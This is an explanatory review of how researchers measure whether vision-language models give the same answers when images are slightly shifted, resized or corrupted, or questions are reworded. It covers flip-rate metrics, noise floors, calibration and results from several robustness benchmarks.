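# Stability under changed images and reworded prompts as a measure of predictability in vision-language models

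## What is being tested, and three meanings of predictability

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read invoices, describe photographs, inspect medical scans and operate computers from screenshots. Before relying on a VLM, an evaluator wants some idea of how it will behave. A common test is to change the input in a way that should not matter, such as shifting the image by a few pixels or rewording the question, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. However, "predictable" has several meanings, and a model that keeps its answers under such changes may be predictable in one sense but not in others.

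Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) give an example of the test in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. They showed a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that Alibaba released in early 2025, and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. They then shifted the picture two pixels to the left, moving the columns cut off at one edge to the other, a change that a person can barely see. The model answered no. Other small shifts often changed the answer too. The model also answered no when they used the original picture but asked, "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

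Researchers call such a change of answer a flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling, so it did not cause these flips. The butterflies did not change, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

### From pixels to an answer

Following an image through the model helps show how two pixels can matter. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on VLMs, divides a VLM into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that handles text, and a part between them, often a small network called a connector, that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

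The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the steps for the butterfly model. Software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. The encoder cuts the resized image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Layers of attention then mix information between patches. The connector compresses each block of four neighboring patches into a single visual token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels, and converts that token into the format the language model uses for pieces of text.

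From there on the language model processes the visual tokens together with the question, exactly as if they were word tokens, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the design. At each step it computes

p(next token | visual tokens, question, answer so far)

and, with sampling off, outputs the most probable token. For a yes/no question this comes down to whether "yes" or "no" has the higher probability.

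The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules one generation later. Companies with closed models publish less about the architecture, but their documentation shows that these models also cut images into patches.

Small changes can enter at every step, including resizing. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who send images to its Claude models, describes an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. On the standard resolution tier, the system shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 to stay within a token limit, then pads the bottom edge to the next multiple of 28. By the same rule, widening a picture from 280 to 281 pixels adds an eleventh column of patches, almost all of it padding. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which uses 32-pixel patches, lists several detail settings, one of which keeps a picture 2,048 pixels square at full size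 while another shrinks it to 1,600 pixels square.

Changing only the size of an image can change a model's answer. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team used a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes fell within two visual tokens, and the model counted three. The team then enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, which added no new detail but spread the stripes over eight tokens, and the model counted four. Here the answer changed from wrong to right, but a flip by itself shows only that two answers differ, not which one is correct.

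For the butterflies, resizing is probably not the cause, because shifting the picture and wrapping it around at the edges leaves its size unchanged. The shift does change how the picture lines up with the fixed patch grid. If the image goes in at close to its original size, every 14-pixel patch loses a two-pixel strip on one side and gains one on the other, so a seventh of its content is new. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) calls the starting point of the grid its phase. Changing the phase changes the tokens produced from the same scene.

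The AllSpark Team measured this in the encoder of Qwen3.8, a much newer model than the one in the butterfly example. They slid a small pattern from the center of one 32-pixel-wide token to the center of the next. The similarity between the single-token features and the original ones fell from 1.00 to 0.68, and averaging the two neighboring tokens raised it only to 0.80. So this sensitivity persists in newer encoders, at least at this level of detail.

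Ding (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, points out that an encoder's sensitivity to shifts comes from dividing the image into patches and from the position codes added to each patch. Plain attention is not the cause, since it treats patches alike wherever they sit. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the representation of about 40 percent of test images in then-leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

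A tokenizer similarly splits the question into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and two strings that look nearly identical to a reader can split quite differently. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING" (*Attention is Case-Sensitive*, 2026). A typing error such as "doctro" for "doctor" can also break a familiar word into fragments that rarely occur together. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that store whole words tend to be more vulnerable to such errors than those that use smaller pieces. A full rewording changes the input more than either capitalization or a typing error, since it changes the words, their order and often the length of the question.

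Flips are still not inevitable. Training can teach a model to give the same answer from different tokens, and most small changes do leave the answer the same. Some flips can happen simply because the model was nearly undecided. The output is all or nothing while the probability behind it is continuous, so a model at 51 percent "yes" needs only a tiny change in probability to answer "no". In the butterfly case, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the probability made large jumps from one small shift to the next, rather than hovering around one half.

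### Which changes should matter

A stability test needs changes to the image or question that leave the correct answer the same. Such a change is called a perturbation, and a perturbation that rewords the question is called a paraphrase. Whether a change qualifies also depends on the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees in either direction, which should not change the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" but could change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" For another test, which used rotations through the full 360 degrees, they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the questions by whether their answers depend on orientation.

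Paraphrases raise the same difficulty, but it is harder to notice. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical VLMs, treats "Is there X?" and "Is there any sign of X?" as the same question. But a radiologist can see a sign of pneumonia in an X-ray without concluding that the patient has pneumonia, so a model that changes its answer between the two wordings may be responding sensibly to slightly different questions. Evaluators often have a language model write the paraphrases, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, so the claim that two wordings are equivalent depends partly on that model's output.

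Other changes should alter the answer. If the evaluator swaps the image for one with three butterflies, or asks about moths instead, a model that gives the same answer as before has failed. *PARC* (2025) tests both kinds of change, in images and in text, and found that VLMs handle simple rephrasing better than variations that change the expected answer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score changes when the caption is paraphrased and, separately, whether the true caption still scores higher than one with an altered meaning. The second measurement is needed because a model that ignored the caption would do perfectly on the first.

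The source of a change also matters. Natural changes occur in ordinary use, such as when someone holds the camera a little differently, crops a scan, or rewords the question. Some of them damage the image, as noise, blur and heavy compression do, and these are called corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has searched for because it makes the model fail. Finding one proves that a failure exists, but it gives little information about how often an ordinary user will run into that failure, and predicting everyday behavior depends on that frequency.

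The line between natural and adversarial changes is not perfectly clear. Rosenfeld and colleagues concentrate on mild changes that do not damage the image, but one of their tests prints red text such as *Answer "Yes"* near the middle of the picture. They did not search for words that would break the model, but ordinary photos rarely contain such an instruction. The two-pixel shift is also a little artificial, because it wraps the left edge of the image around to the right, which no real camera does. Shifman and Weiss found that this difference can matter, since image models built to withstand wrap-around shifts could still be fooled by realistic one-pixel shifts 11 percent of the time.

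### Three things "predictable" can mean

Stability means that a model's answer stays the same under changes that should not matter. Of the three meanings of predictability, it is the closest to the butterfly test, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect it of any reliable model. Stability is practical to measure because an evaluator only has to compare the model's answers with each other and does not need to know the correct ones. For the same reason, the measurement cannot show whether a stable answer is correct.

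"Predictable" can also describe a model whose confidence indicates when it will fail. When the model is about to give a wrong answer, it should attach a low probability to that answer to warn the user. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense and scores predictability separately from robustness to changed inputs. A useful warning requires confidence to match the success rate, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time (calibration), and to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination).

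In the third meaning, a model is predictable if a person or a separate program can work out beforehand what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research field around this question. It focuses on predicting whether an output will be correct or safe, which is usually more useful to know than the exact words. The paper counts a model's own confidence as one possible source of forecasts, alongside humans and external predictive models, so the last two meanings overlap. They are still worth separating, because a forecaster who has never seen the model's confidence can learn from a record of the model's successes and failures, and may do well even when the confidence is uninformative.

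A model can be perfectly stable even when its errors are hard to predict. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every yes/no question. No shift, blur or paraphrase will change its answer, so it gets a perfect stability score. On a test where half the correct answers are "yes", it is right half the time, the same as random guessing. If it reports 50 percent confidence every time, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. An outside forecaster can easily predict what the model will answer, but would have to know the correct answer to predict whether the model will be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about a system that always outputs one label. Predicting where that system fails means learning to solve the original problem.

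*PSF-Med* marks some of the medical models it tested as having a "degenerate yes-bias". An evaluator who looked only at flips could rank such a model above one that uses the X-ray.

A model might answer every question correctly when the image is upright and wrongly when it is upside down. Turning the images over would flip its answer to every yes/no question, so by that test it could hardly be more fragile. Yet a user could tell when to trust it by checking whether the image is upright, and could turn any upside-down photographs round in advance. This would work even if the model's own confidence were no help, for example if it were 99 percent confident in its wrong answers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that a system that is not robust can still be useful if people can anticipate the conditions under which it works.

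Real models fail less regularly than the one in the invented case. OpenAI's documentation warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down images, but that is too vague to predict which images they will get wrong. Some real failures come close to the invented case. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs to copy out the colors of a square grid as a table of numbers. With three colors, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 97.3 percent of the 6-by-6 grids entirely right and none of the 9-by-9 grids. Someone who knew only the size of the grid could have predicted nearly all of those results. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, got 97.3 percent of the 9-by-9 grids right and failed on every 20-by-20 grid, so predicting failures from grid size would require a separate rule for each model.

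The invented models prove only that stability and the other two kinds of predictability don't have to occur together. In practice they might still be correlated. A question that is too hard for a model could easily produce flips, low confidence and wrong answers all at once, and counting flips would then be an easy way to find such questions. The butterfly picture gives some reason to doubt this. If the probability of "yes" jumps from well above one half to well below it, the model has been confident in a wrong answer at least once, and a user who saw only one version of the picture may have had no warning. How far does evidence of stability also support the claims that a model's confidence will reveal its failures and that someone outside can forecast them?

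## How stability is scored

Comparing stability with correctness or confidence requires a stability score, which researchers compute in several ways. The same set of answers, shown below, can have a flip rate of 7 percent or 36 percent, depending only on what the evaluator counts.

### Counting flips

Suppose an evaluator puts N questions to a model, each in its original form and in several variants. Let a(i,0) be the model's answer to the original form of question i, and a(i,j) its answer to variant j. A flip is any case where a(i,j) differs from a(i,0). Two rates follow directly:

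per-variant flip rate = (number of flips) / (number of variants tested, over all questions)

any-flip rate = (number of questions with at least one flip) / N

The per-variant rate estimates how often a single change alters the answer. The any-flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one tested change alters the answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues report both rates. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) also reports both, under the names "instance flip rate" and "image vulnerability".

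Rosenfeld and colleagues also compute answer entropy, which measures how spread out the answers to one question are:

H(i) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of answers to question i that equal a, including the answer to the original. The sum runs over the distinct answers. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 1 when the answers to a yes/no question split evenly.

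A fourth measure compares every answer with every other answer:

pairwise agreement = (number of pairs of answers that match) / (number of pairs)

Three invented questions with four variants each show how the measures differ.

| Original answer | Answers to the variants | Variants that flip | Any flip? | Entropy (bits) | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes, yes, yes, yes | 0 of 4 | no | 0 | 10 of 10 |
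| yes | yes, yes, no, yes | 1 of 4 | yes | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| yes | no, no, no, no | 4 of 4 | yes | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |

Across the three questions, the per-variant flip rate is 5 out of 12, or 42 percent, and the any-flip rate is 67 percent. Entropy and pairwise agreement are the same in the last two rows because both measures treat the original as another version of the question. That makes sense if the original is only the wording a benchmark's author happened to choose. *PSF-Med* instead compares each paraphrase with the original, because clinical protocols often contain a standard question. The choice may not matter much in practice, since on 500 *PSF-Med* questions the any-flip rate and the pairwise disagreement rate had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

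### Why accuracy can hide flips

Some evaluators skip the individual answers and compare accuracy before and after the change. Rabanser and colleagues, who test AI agents, divide one by the other and cap the result at 1:

robustness = min(accuracy on changed inputs / accuracy on original inputs, 1)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. When all the questions are reworded, 10 of its right answers become wrong and 9 of its wrong answers become right, so it now gets 69 right. Accuracy has fallen by one point and the robustness score is 0.99, even though 19 answers flipped. If 9 right answers had become wrong and 10 wrong answers had become right, accuracy would have risen to 71 percent and the cap would have produced a perfect score of 1, again with 19 flips. On questions with more than two options, an answer can also flip from one wrong option to another, which doesn't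 affect accuracy.

Real results show similar cancellation. When Wani and colleagues shifted images shown to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, a net loss of 76 correct answers from 1,312 changes. Rotation was less balanced, with 390 correct answers becoming wrong and 262 wrong answers becoming correct.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found the same pattern in a text-only test in which models called software tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, got 81.5 percent of the calls right with one wording and 81.7 percent with another. The reported standard deviation of the matched differences implies that 20 of 750 outcomes changed, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other.

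The accuracy ratio may be the right measure for a company that only wants to know how many invoices a model will read correctly per month. But it poorly predicts whether the model's answer on a particular invoice would stay the same if the scan were slightly different.

### Why more variants find more flips

An any-flip rate can only rise as the evaluator adds variants, because each one is another chance for the answer to change. If every variant flipped the answer with probability f, independently of the others, then with k variants the expected any-flip rate would be

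1 − (1 − f)^k

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, a set of questions about natural photographs, the per-variant flip rate was 7 percent. If the 27 variants were independent, the any-flip rate would be 1 − 0.93^27, or about 86 percent. They observed a rate of 36 percent.

The flips cluster on certain questions. A rate of 7 percent over 27 variants comes to an average of 1.9 flips per question, but only 36 percent of the questions had any flips, so those questions must have had about five each. The flips also cluster within the eight sideways shifts. If flips were independent, a per-variant rate of 6 percent would mean that 39 percent of questions flipped at least once, but only 17 percent did. Slightly shrinking the image had only one variant, so the per-variant rate and the share of questions that flipped were necessarily the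 same, at 8 percent.

Questions probably differ in how close the model is to changing its answer, and some variants are nearly identical. For example, an answer that survives a shift of 12 pixels is more likely than average to survive a shift of 16. Whatever the mix of causes, the clustering of flips is somewhat encouraging for predicting them, since an answer that has flipped once is much more likely to flip again than one that hasn't.

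It also means that nobody can convert an any-flip rate from one test into the rate another test would have found. The formula holds only if flips are independent, and the amount of clustering varies with the model, the questions and the variants. Any-flip rates from tests with different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable. A model with an any-flip rate of 20 percent over 3 variants could easily be less stable than one with a rate of 36 percent over 27.

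After filtering, the questions in *PSF-Med* have an average of 2.7 paraphrases each for the X-rays from Boston and 4.0 for those from Spain, so an any-flip rate would tend to be higher on the Spanish set even if the model were equally stable on both. The paper's formula defines an any-flip rate, but the caption of its main results table describes the numbers as per-paraphrase rates. With 3.5 independent paraphrases per question, a per-paraphrase rate of 10 percent would correspond to an any-flip rate of about 31 percent.

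An evaluator with the raw answers can fix this by drawing the same number and kinds of variants for every question in both tests. A reader with only the published numbers should compare per-variant rates, and only for similar changes.

### Free-text answers

All the measures so far need a rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. This is easy for "yes" and "no", but for open questions, comparing the text letter by letter would produce many false flips. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues give an example of a model answering three versions of a question with "bus lane", "buses can travel independently on bus lanes" and "bus lanes". No two of these strings match, although all three answers refer to the same thing.

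The usual remedy is to compare answers by semantic similarity. A separate language model turns each of two answers into an embedding, and the evaluator measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. In *MM-R³*, a benchmark of consistency under rewording, restyled images and masked objects, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) count two answers as consistent if their similarity is above 0.7. They chose that cut-off after looking at an existing benchmark of sentence pairs rated for similarity. The score for a question is the share of its answer pairs that pass. When a model answered three rewordings of a question about the material of some vessels with "copper", "copper" and "yes", one of the three pairs passed, so the score was 33.3 percent.

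A similarity cut-off will misclassify some pairs of answers. In *MM-R³*'s example, "person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of 54.4 on a scale of 100, so a model that used both for the same man would count as inconsistent. Counting contradictory answers as consistent is probably more worrying. "There is a fracture" and "there is no fracture" share nearly all their words, and an embedding can place them close together even though a doctor would treat the two patients differently. Chou and colleagues also report the average similarity, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off but doesn't show how many answers changed. They limit the problem by asking the models for very short answers.

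### PARC's combined score

The model from the previous section that answers "yes" to everything would get a perfect score if only consistency were measured. *PARC* therefore adds a score that combines accuracy with certainty, where certainty depends on how many answer options remain plausible under the model's predictions.

*PARC* uses conformal prediction to decide which options count as plausible. This method turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The evaluator first takes a batch of questions with known answers, records the probability the model gave to each correct option, and finds the cut-off that about 90 percent of those probabilities reach. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability reaches that cut-off. As long as the new questions resemble the earlier batch, the set will contain the correct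 option about 90 percent of the time.

If C is that set and P is the set of all options, then

certainty = 1 − (|C| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

where the bars mean "number of options in". Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and a model gives four options the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Two options make it into the set, so the certainty is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. With only one option in the set the certainty would be 1, and with all four it would be 0.

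This is better than taking certainty directly from the model's probabilities, because it accounts for how the model did on earlier questions. A model that is often confidently wrong gives the correct option a low probability on many of those questions. That lowers the cut-off, so each set includes more options and the certainty falls.

The combined score, which *PARC* calls reliability, is

reliability = (2 · accuracy − 1) · certainty

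A model with accuracy 0.8 and certainty 0.7 scores 0.42. A model with accuracy 0.2 and the same certainty scores −0.42, where the negative sign means it is confidently wrong. A model with zero certainty scores 0 whatever its accuracy.

These numbers need a correction for chance. Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right, but only 27 percent of the questions in MMBench, a benchmark with 3.7 options per question on average. Rewording can also change the odds. "Which object is red?" may have one correct option out of three, while "Which object is not red?" has two. For accuracy and consistency, *PARC* rescales a score s against the score s_rand that guessing would produce:

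corrected score = (s − s_rand) / (1 − s_rand) if s is at least s_rand

corrected score = (s − s_rand) / s_rand if s is lower

A corrected score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level and −1 is the worst possible. For example, two random yes/no answers agree half the time, so a raw consistency of 75 percent becomes a corrected score of 0.5.

For reliability, the correction replaces accuracy with accuracy^m, where m = log 2 / log(1/s_rand) and s_rand is the accuracy of guessing. This makes the score exactly zero at chance level. (The supplement to *PARC* prints 2 instead of log 2 in one step of the derivation, which would give the wrong exponent.)

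*PARC* states that a reliability score guarantees minimum values for certainty and corrected accuracy. Certainty should be at least the absolute value of the score, and if the score is positive, corrected accuracy should be at least the score. The certainty guarantee always holds, because reliability is certainty multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. The accuracy guarantee always holds when chance is 50 percent, but can fail otherwise. With chance at 27 percent, for example, a model with 90 percent accuracy and full certainty gets a reliability of 0.89 but a corrected accuracy of only 0.86. The gap is small, but it means that corrected accuracy isn't guaranteed to reach the reliability score on benchmarks like MMBench.

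The score rewards being right and having few plausible alternatives, both of which plain consistency ignores. On a balanced test, the model that always says "yes" gets a reliability of 0. However, reliability describes only one wording or one version of the images at a time. A model could get 80 percent of yes/no questions right under each of two wordings but miss a different 20 percent each time, so 40 percent of its answers would flip. Readers therefore also need to know consistency, which *PARC* reports separately.

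The score also doesn't show whether a model is uncertain on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and are uncertain on 20. One is uncertain on exactly the 20 it gets wrong, and the other on 10 it gets wrong and 10 it gets right. Multiplying average accuracy by average certainty gives both a reliability of 0.48, but only the first model's uncertainty would reliably warn users of wrong answers.

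### The noise floor

Some answers change even when the input stays the same. The rate of these changes is the noise floor, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing it.

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frontier VLM would keep its diagnoses under pressure. Its two experiments started with the same 60 image questions from the Italian state medical exam and set the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling. The starting answers still differed between the experiments on 3 of the 60 questions, and on 5 when a blank picture replaced the medical image. This puts the floor, the rate at which answers change on identical inputs, at 5 to 8 percent. The estimate is rough because there were so few questions, and 3 changes out of 60 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent.

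A model's output can vary even with sampling turned off (temperature zero), which should make it deterministic. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, cite work that traces part of this variation to rounding. Computers round each result when they add long lists of numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order can change with the batch. The difference is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model chooses, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. In their own tests of text-based clinical agents, three of four models that they ran locally gave the same result every time at temperature zero, while a model hosted by a provider did not.

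Repeated runs make it possible to separate noise from real sensitivity. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question with probability p and to a variant with probability q. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its noise floor, and two runs of the variant disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that one run of each disagrees with probability

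average of the two floors + (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the floors are 0.18 and 0.42, their average is 0.30, and the expected flip rate is 0.34. The change in wording had a large effect, lowering the chance of a "yes" by 20 percentage points, but it added only 4 points to the flip rate. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore weak evidence that a model is insensitive to the change.

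The evaluator should measure both floors. In the same example, if the original were the question with probability 0.7, its own floor would be 0.42 and the flip rate of 0.34 would fall below it. An evaluator who had rerun only the original might conclude that the rewording made no difference. Running both versions several times gives estimates of p and q that the evaluator can compare directly. With only one run of each, the evaluator can still check across many questions whether more answers move from "yes" to "no" than the other way, though opposite effects on different questions would cancel.

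An any-flip rate over 27 variants should be compared with the any-flip rate over 27 reruns of the unchanged question, because more reruns also create more chances for a flip. If the floor is 5 percent per rerun and the flips are independent, 27 reruns would produce at least one flip on about 75 percent of questions. Flips from noise, like other flips, are presumably concentrated on questions where the model's top answers are nearly tied, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be large.

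Chou and colleagues included repeated runs in *MM-R³*. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, exactly the same question four times, 85.4 percent of its answer pairs were consistent, compared with 60.9 percent when they reworded the question. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model that they ran at temperature zero, consistency fell from 100 percent on repeated questions to 48.5 percent on reworded ones, so noise cannot explain that drop.

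Comparisons with the floor can be misleading if the two numbers are on different scales. Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But their figure for rewording is a standard deviation across individual test items, while their figure for rerunning is a standard deviation of whole-run averages, which is bound to be much smaller. Their other numbers allow a fairer comparison for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The correlation between its runs implies that two identical runs disagreed on about 1.3 percent of items, while two wordings disagreed on 2.7 to 4.4 percent. The effect of rewording was therefore still larger, but by a factor of two to three and a half rather than the reported 16.

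Noise also limits comparisons between accuracy scores. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how VLMs count, ran every model three times in each condition. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ√2, and a gap has to exceed about 1.96 times that to stand out from the noise. Pooled over all models, σ was 0.70 percentage points, so the smallest meaningful gap was 1.93 points. But σ varied widely between models. It was 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in its steadiest condition and reached 2.47 for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. With a σ of 2.47, two single runs would have to differ by almost 7 points for the gap to be meaningful.

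### Choices that move the score

Before stability can be scored, software has to classify the model's answers. *PSF-Med* searches each output for words such as "present" or "absent" and, if it finds none, looks at the first token. It leaves out anything it can't classify, including refusals and hedges such as "possibly". These exclusions removed between 3.2 and 8.7 percent of responses. As a result, the score misses cases where a model changes its answer from "yes" to "cannot determine" when a doctor rewords the question, even though the doctor would care about that change.

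An evaluator can bound the effect of dropping questions. Suppose 5 of 100 questions are dropped and 10 of the other 95 flip. The reported flip rate is 10.5 percent, but the rate over all 100 questions could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the dropped questions flipped, to 15 percent, if all of them did. In Felizzi and colleagues' reruns, three of the five disagreements on blank images were between an answer and a refusal, so excluding refusals would have cut that noise floor by more than half.

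Chen and colleagues instead keep unreadable outputs and count them as wrong. In their results, malformed output made up 30 percent of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but less than 1 percent of those of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Part of a weak model's apparent sensitivity may therefore be trouble with the answer format. Rosenfeld and colleagues convert answers to lowercase and remove final periods and stray spaces before comparing them, since "Yes." and "yes" would otherwise count as different.

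Wani and colleagues avoid parsing written answers by computing the probability that the model assigns to each option, given the image and the question, and taking the most probable one. This gives a usable answer to every question and shows how much more probable the top option was than the others. But users read generated text, and a model that ranks "B" highest among the listed options might, if left to write freely, explain that the picture is too blurry to tell. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models often restrict. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from such scoring choices.

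Finally, someone has to check that the paraphrases mean the same thing. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for ten equivalent versions of each question, and describe no separate check of the results. *PSF-Med* had GPT-5-mini review each pair and kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the verdict on 458 of 500 pairs. This is somewhat reassuring, but two language models may well make the same mistakes. For *MM-R³*, people read 300 of the rewordings and judged 93 percent of them equivalent.

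Faulty rewordings matter more when the flip rate is low. If 7 percent of rewordings are faulty, they could in principle account for all of a per-variant flip rate of 7 percent. In *MM-R³*, GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers on 39 percent of pairs. At the same fault rate, about 14 percent of pairs would contain at least one faulty rewording, and identical reruns were inconsistent on 15 percent. Subtracting both in full is crude but fairly harsh, and it leaves about 10 percentage points that look like real sensitivity to wording.

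### When a test finds no flips

A test may find no flips at all, but that does not show that the flip rate is zero. If the true any-flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent questions is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives roughly

r ≈ 3/n

If none of 100 questions produces a flip, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the any-flip rate is below about 3 percent for questions and variants like those in the test.

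Here n has to be the number of questions, because flips cluster by question and the comparisons on one question are far from independent. Suppose an evaluator tries 27 variants of each of 100 questions and sees no flips. Dividing 3 by the 2,700 comparisons would put the flip rate below about 0.1 percent, but the model might flip constantly on 2 percent of questions, and the sample of 100 could have missed them all. To support a claim of less than 0.1 percent, the evaluator would need about 3,000 different questions with no flips.

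## Experiments that change the image

Researchers tested image models on damaged pictures well before VLMs were common. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as heavy compression, each at several levels of severity, to the photographs of a standard classification benchmark. Most later corruption tests use the same method. For VLMs, a more severe corruption is often no harder than a milder one, although many of these tests are built on the assumption that it is.

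### Damaged images

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of change to the images in two multiple-choice benchmarks. They used 42 of the changes at three severities and the other seven in a single form, making 133 settings. They tested 11 open models from four families, ranging in size from 4 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Two are "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and the main comparison covers the other nine. On MMBench, those nine answered 85 to 91 percent of the original questions correctly, and most mild corruptions lowered their accuracy by one percentage point or less. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for the three Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points.

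| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Grainy "shot" noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |

Severe compression hardly affects these models, even though the images look terrible to a person, while mild glass blur lowers their scores by 7 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that warping and local scrambling disrupt the content of individual patches, whereas compression and noise leave everything roughly in place. Model families also differ. Severe shot noise lowered the InternVL3.5 models' scores by 12.4 points, more than twice the drop for Qwen3-VL.

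The odd glass blur result may partly reflect how the software defines severity. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels and smooths the result, and the published settings increase only the smoothing. If the amount of swapping stayed the same, the "severe" version may have hidden the scrambled pixels better. The enlargement result is also puzzling, because the AllSpark Team's model counted the stripes on a shoe correctly only after the team had enlarged the whole photograph. The enlargement that lowered the score by 29 points presumably removed part of the picture, perhaps because the software cropped it back to its original size. The published settings give only the scale factor, so they don't show whether this happened.

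Across all graded corruptions, the loss did not rise steadily with severity in 30 percent of cases on MMBench and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional-level questions. Saxena and colleagues treat these reversals as real model behavior because their runs were deterministic, but a deterministic run only guarantees the same result on the same questions. They used 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, so each question is worth about 0.2 points, and most losses were within one point. A different sample of questions could easily have reversed the order of two severities. The glass blur reversal is better evidence because it is larger and appears on both benchmarks.

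When corruptions are more severe, a larger share of the flips go from right to wrong. With mild corruptions on MMBench, 1.8 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1 percent from wrong to right. With severe ones, the figures were 6.3 and 1.8 percent. Mild changes seem partly to flip answers on which the model was nearly undecided, in either direction, while severe changes remove information it needed.

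Closed models don't seem to handle image noise much better than open ones. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that accept several kinds of input, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise lowered scores by an average of 11.6 points for the six closed models and 11.3 for the eight open ones, although the closed models were more accurate on clean inputs. Reasoning before answering didn't help either in Saxena and colleagues' tests. Averaged over all 133 settings on MMBench, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost about 2.5 points when it answered directly, and its "thinking" version lost 3.0.

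A loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the starting accuracy. In *BRUCE* (2026), a corruption benchmark of scientific questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the undamaged questions right in one multiple-choice chemistry set, so no corruption could lower its score. *BRUCE* attributes the zero to the difficulty of the questions, but a problem with the answer format seems more likely, because guessing would normally get some right.

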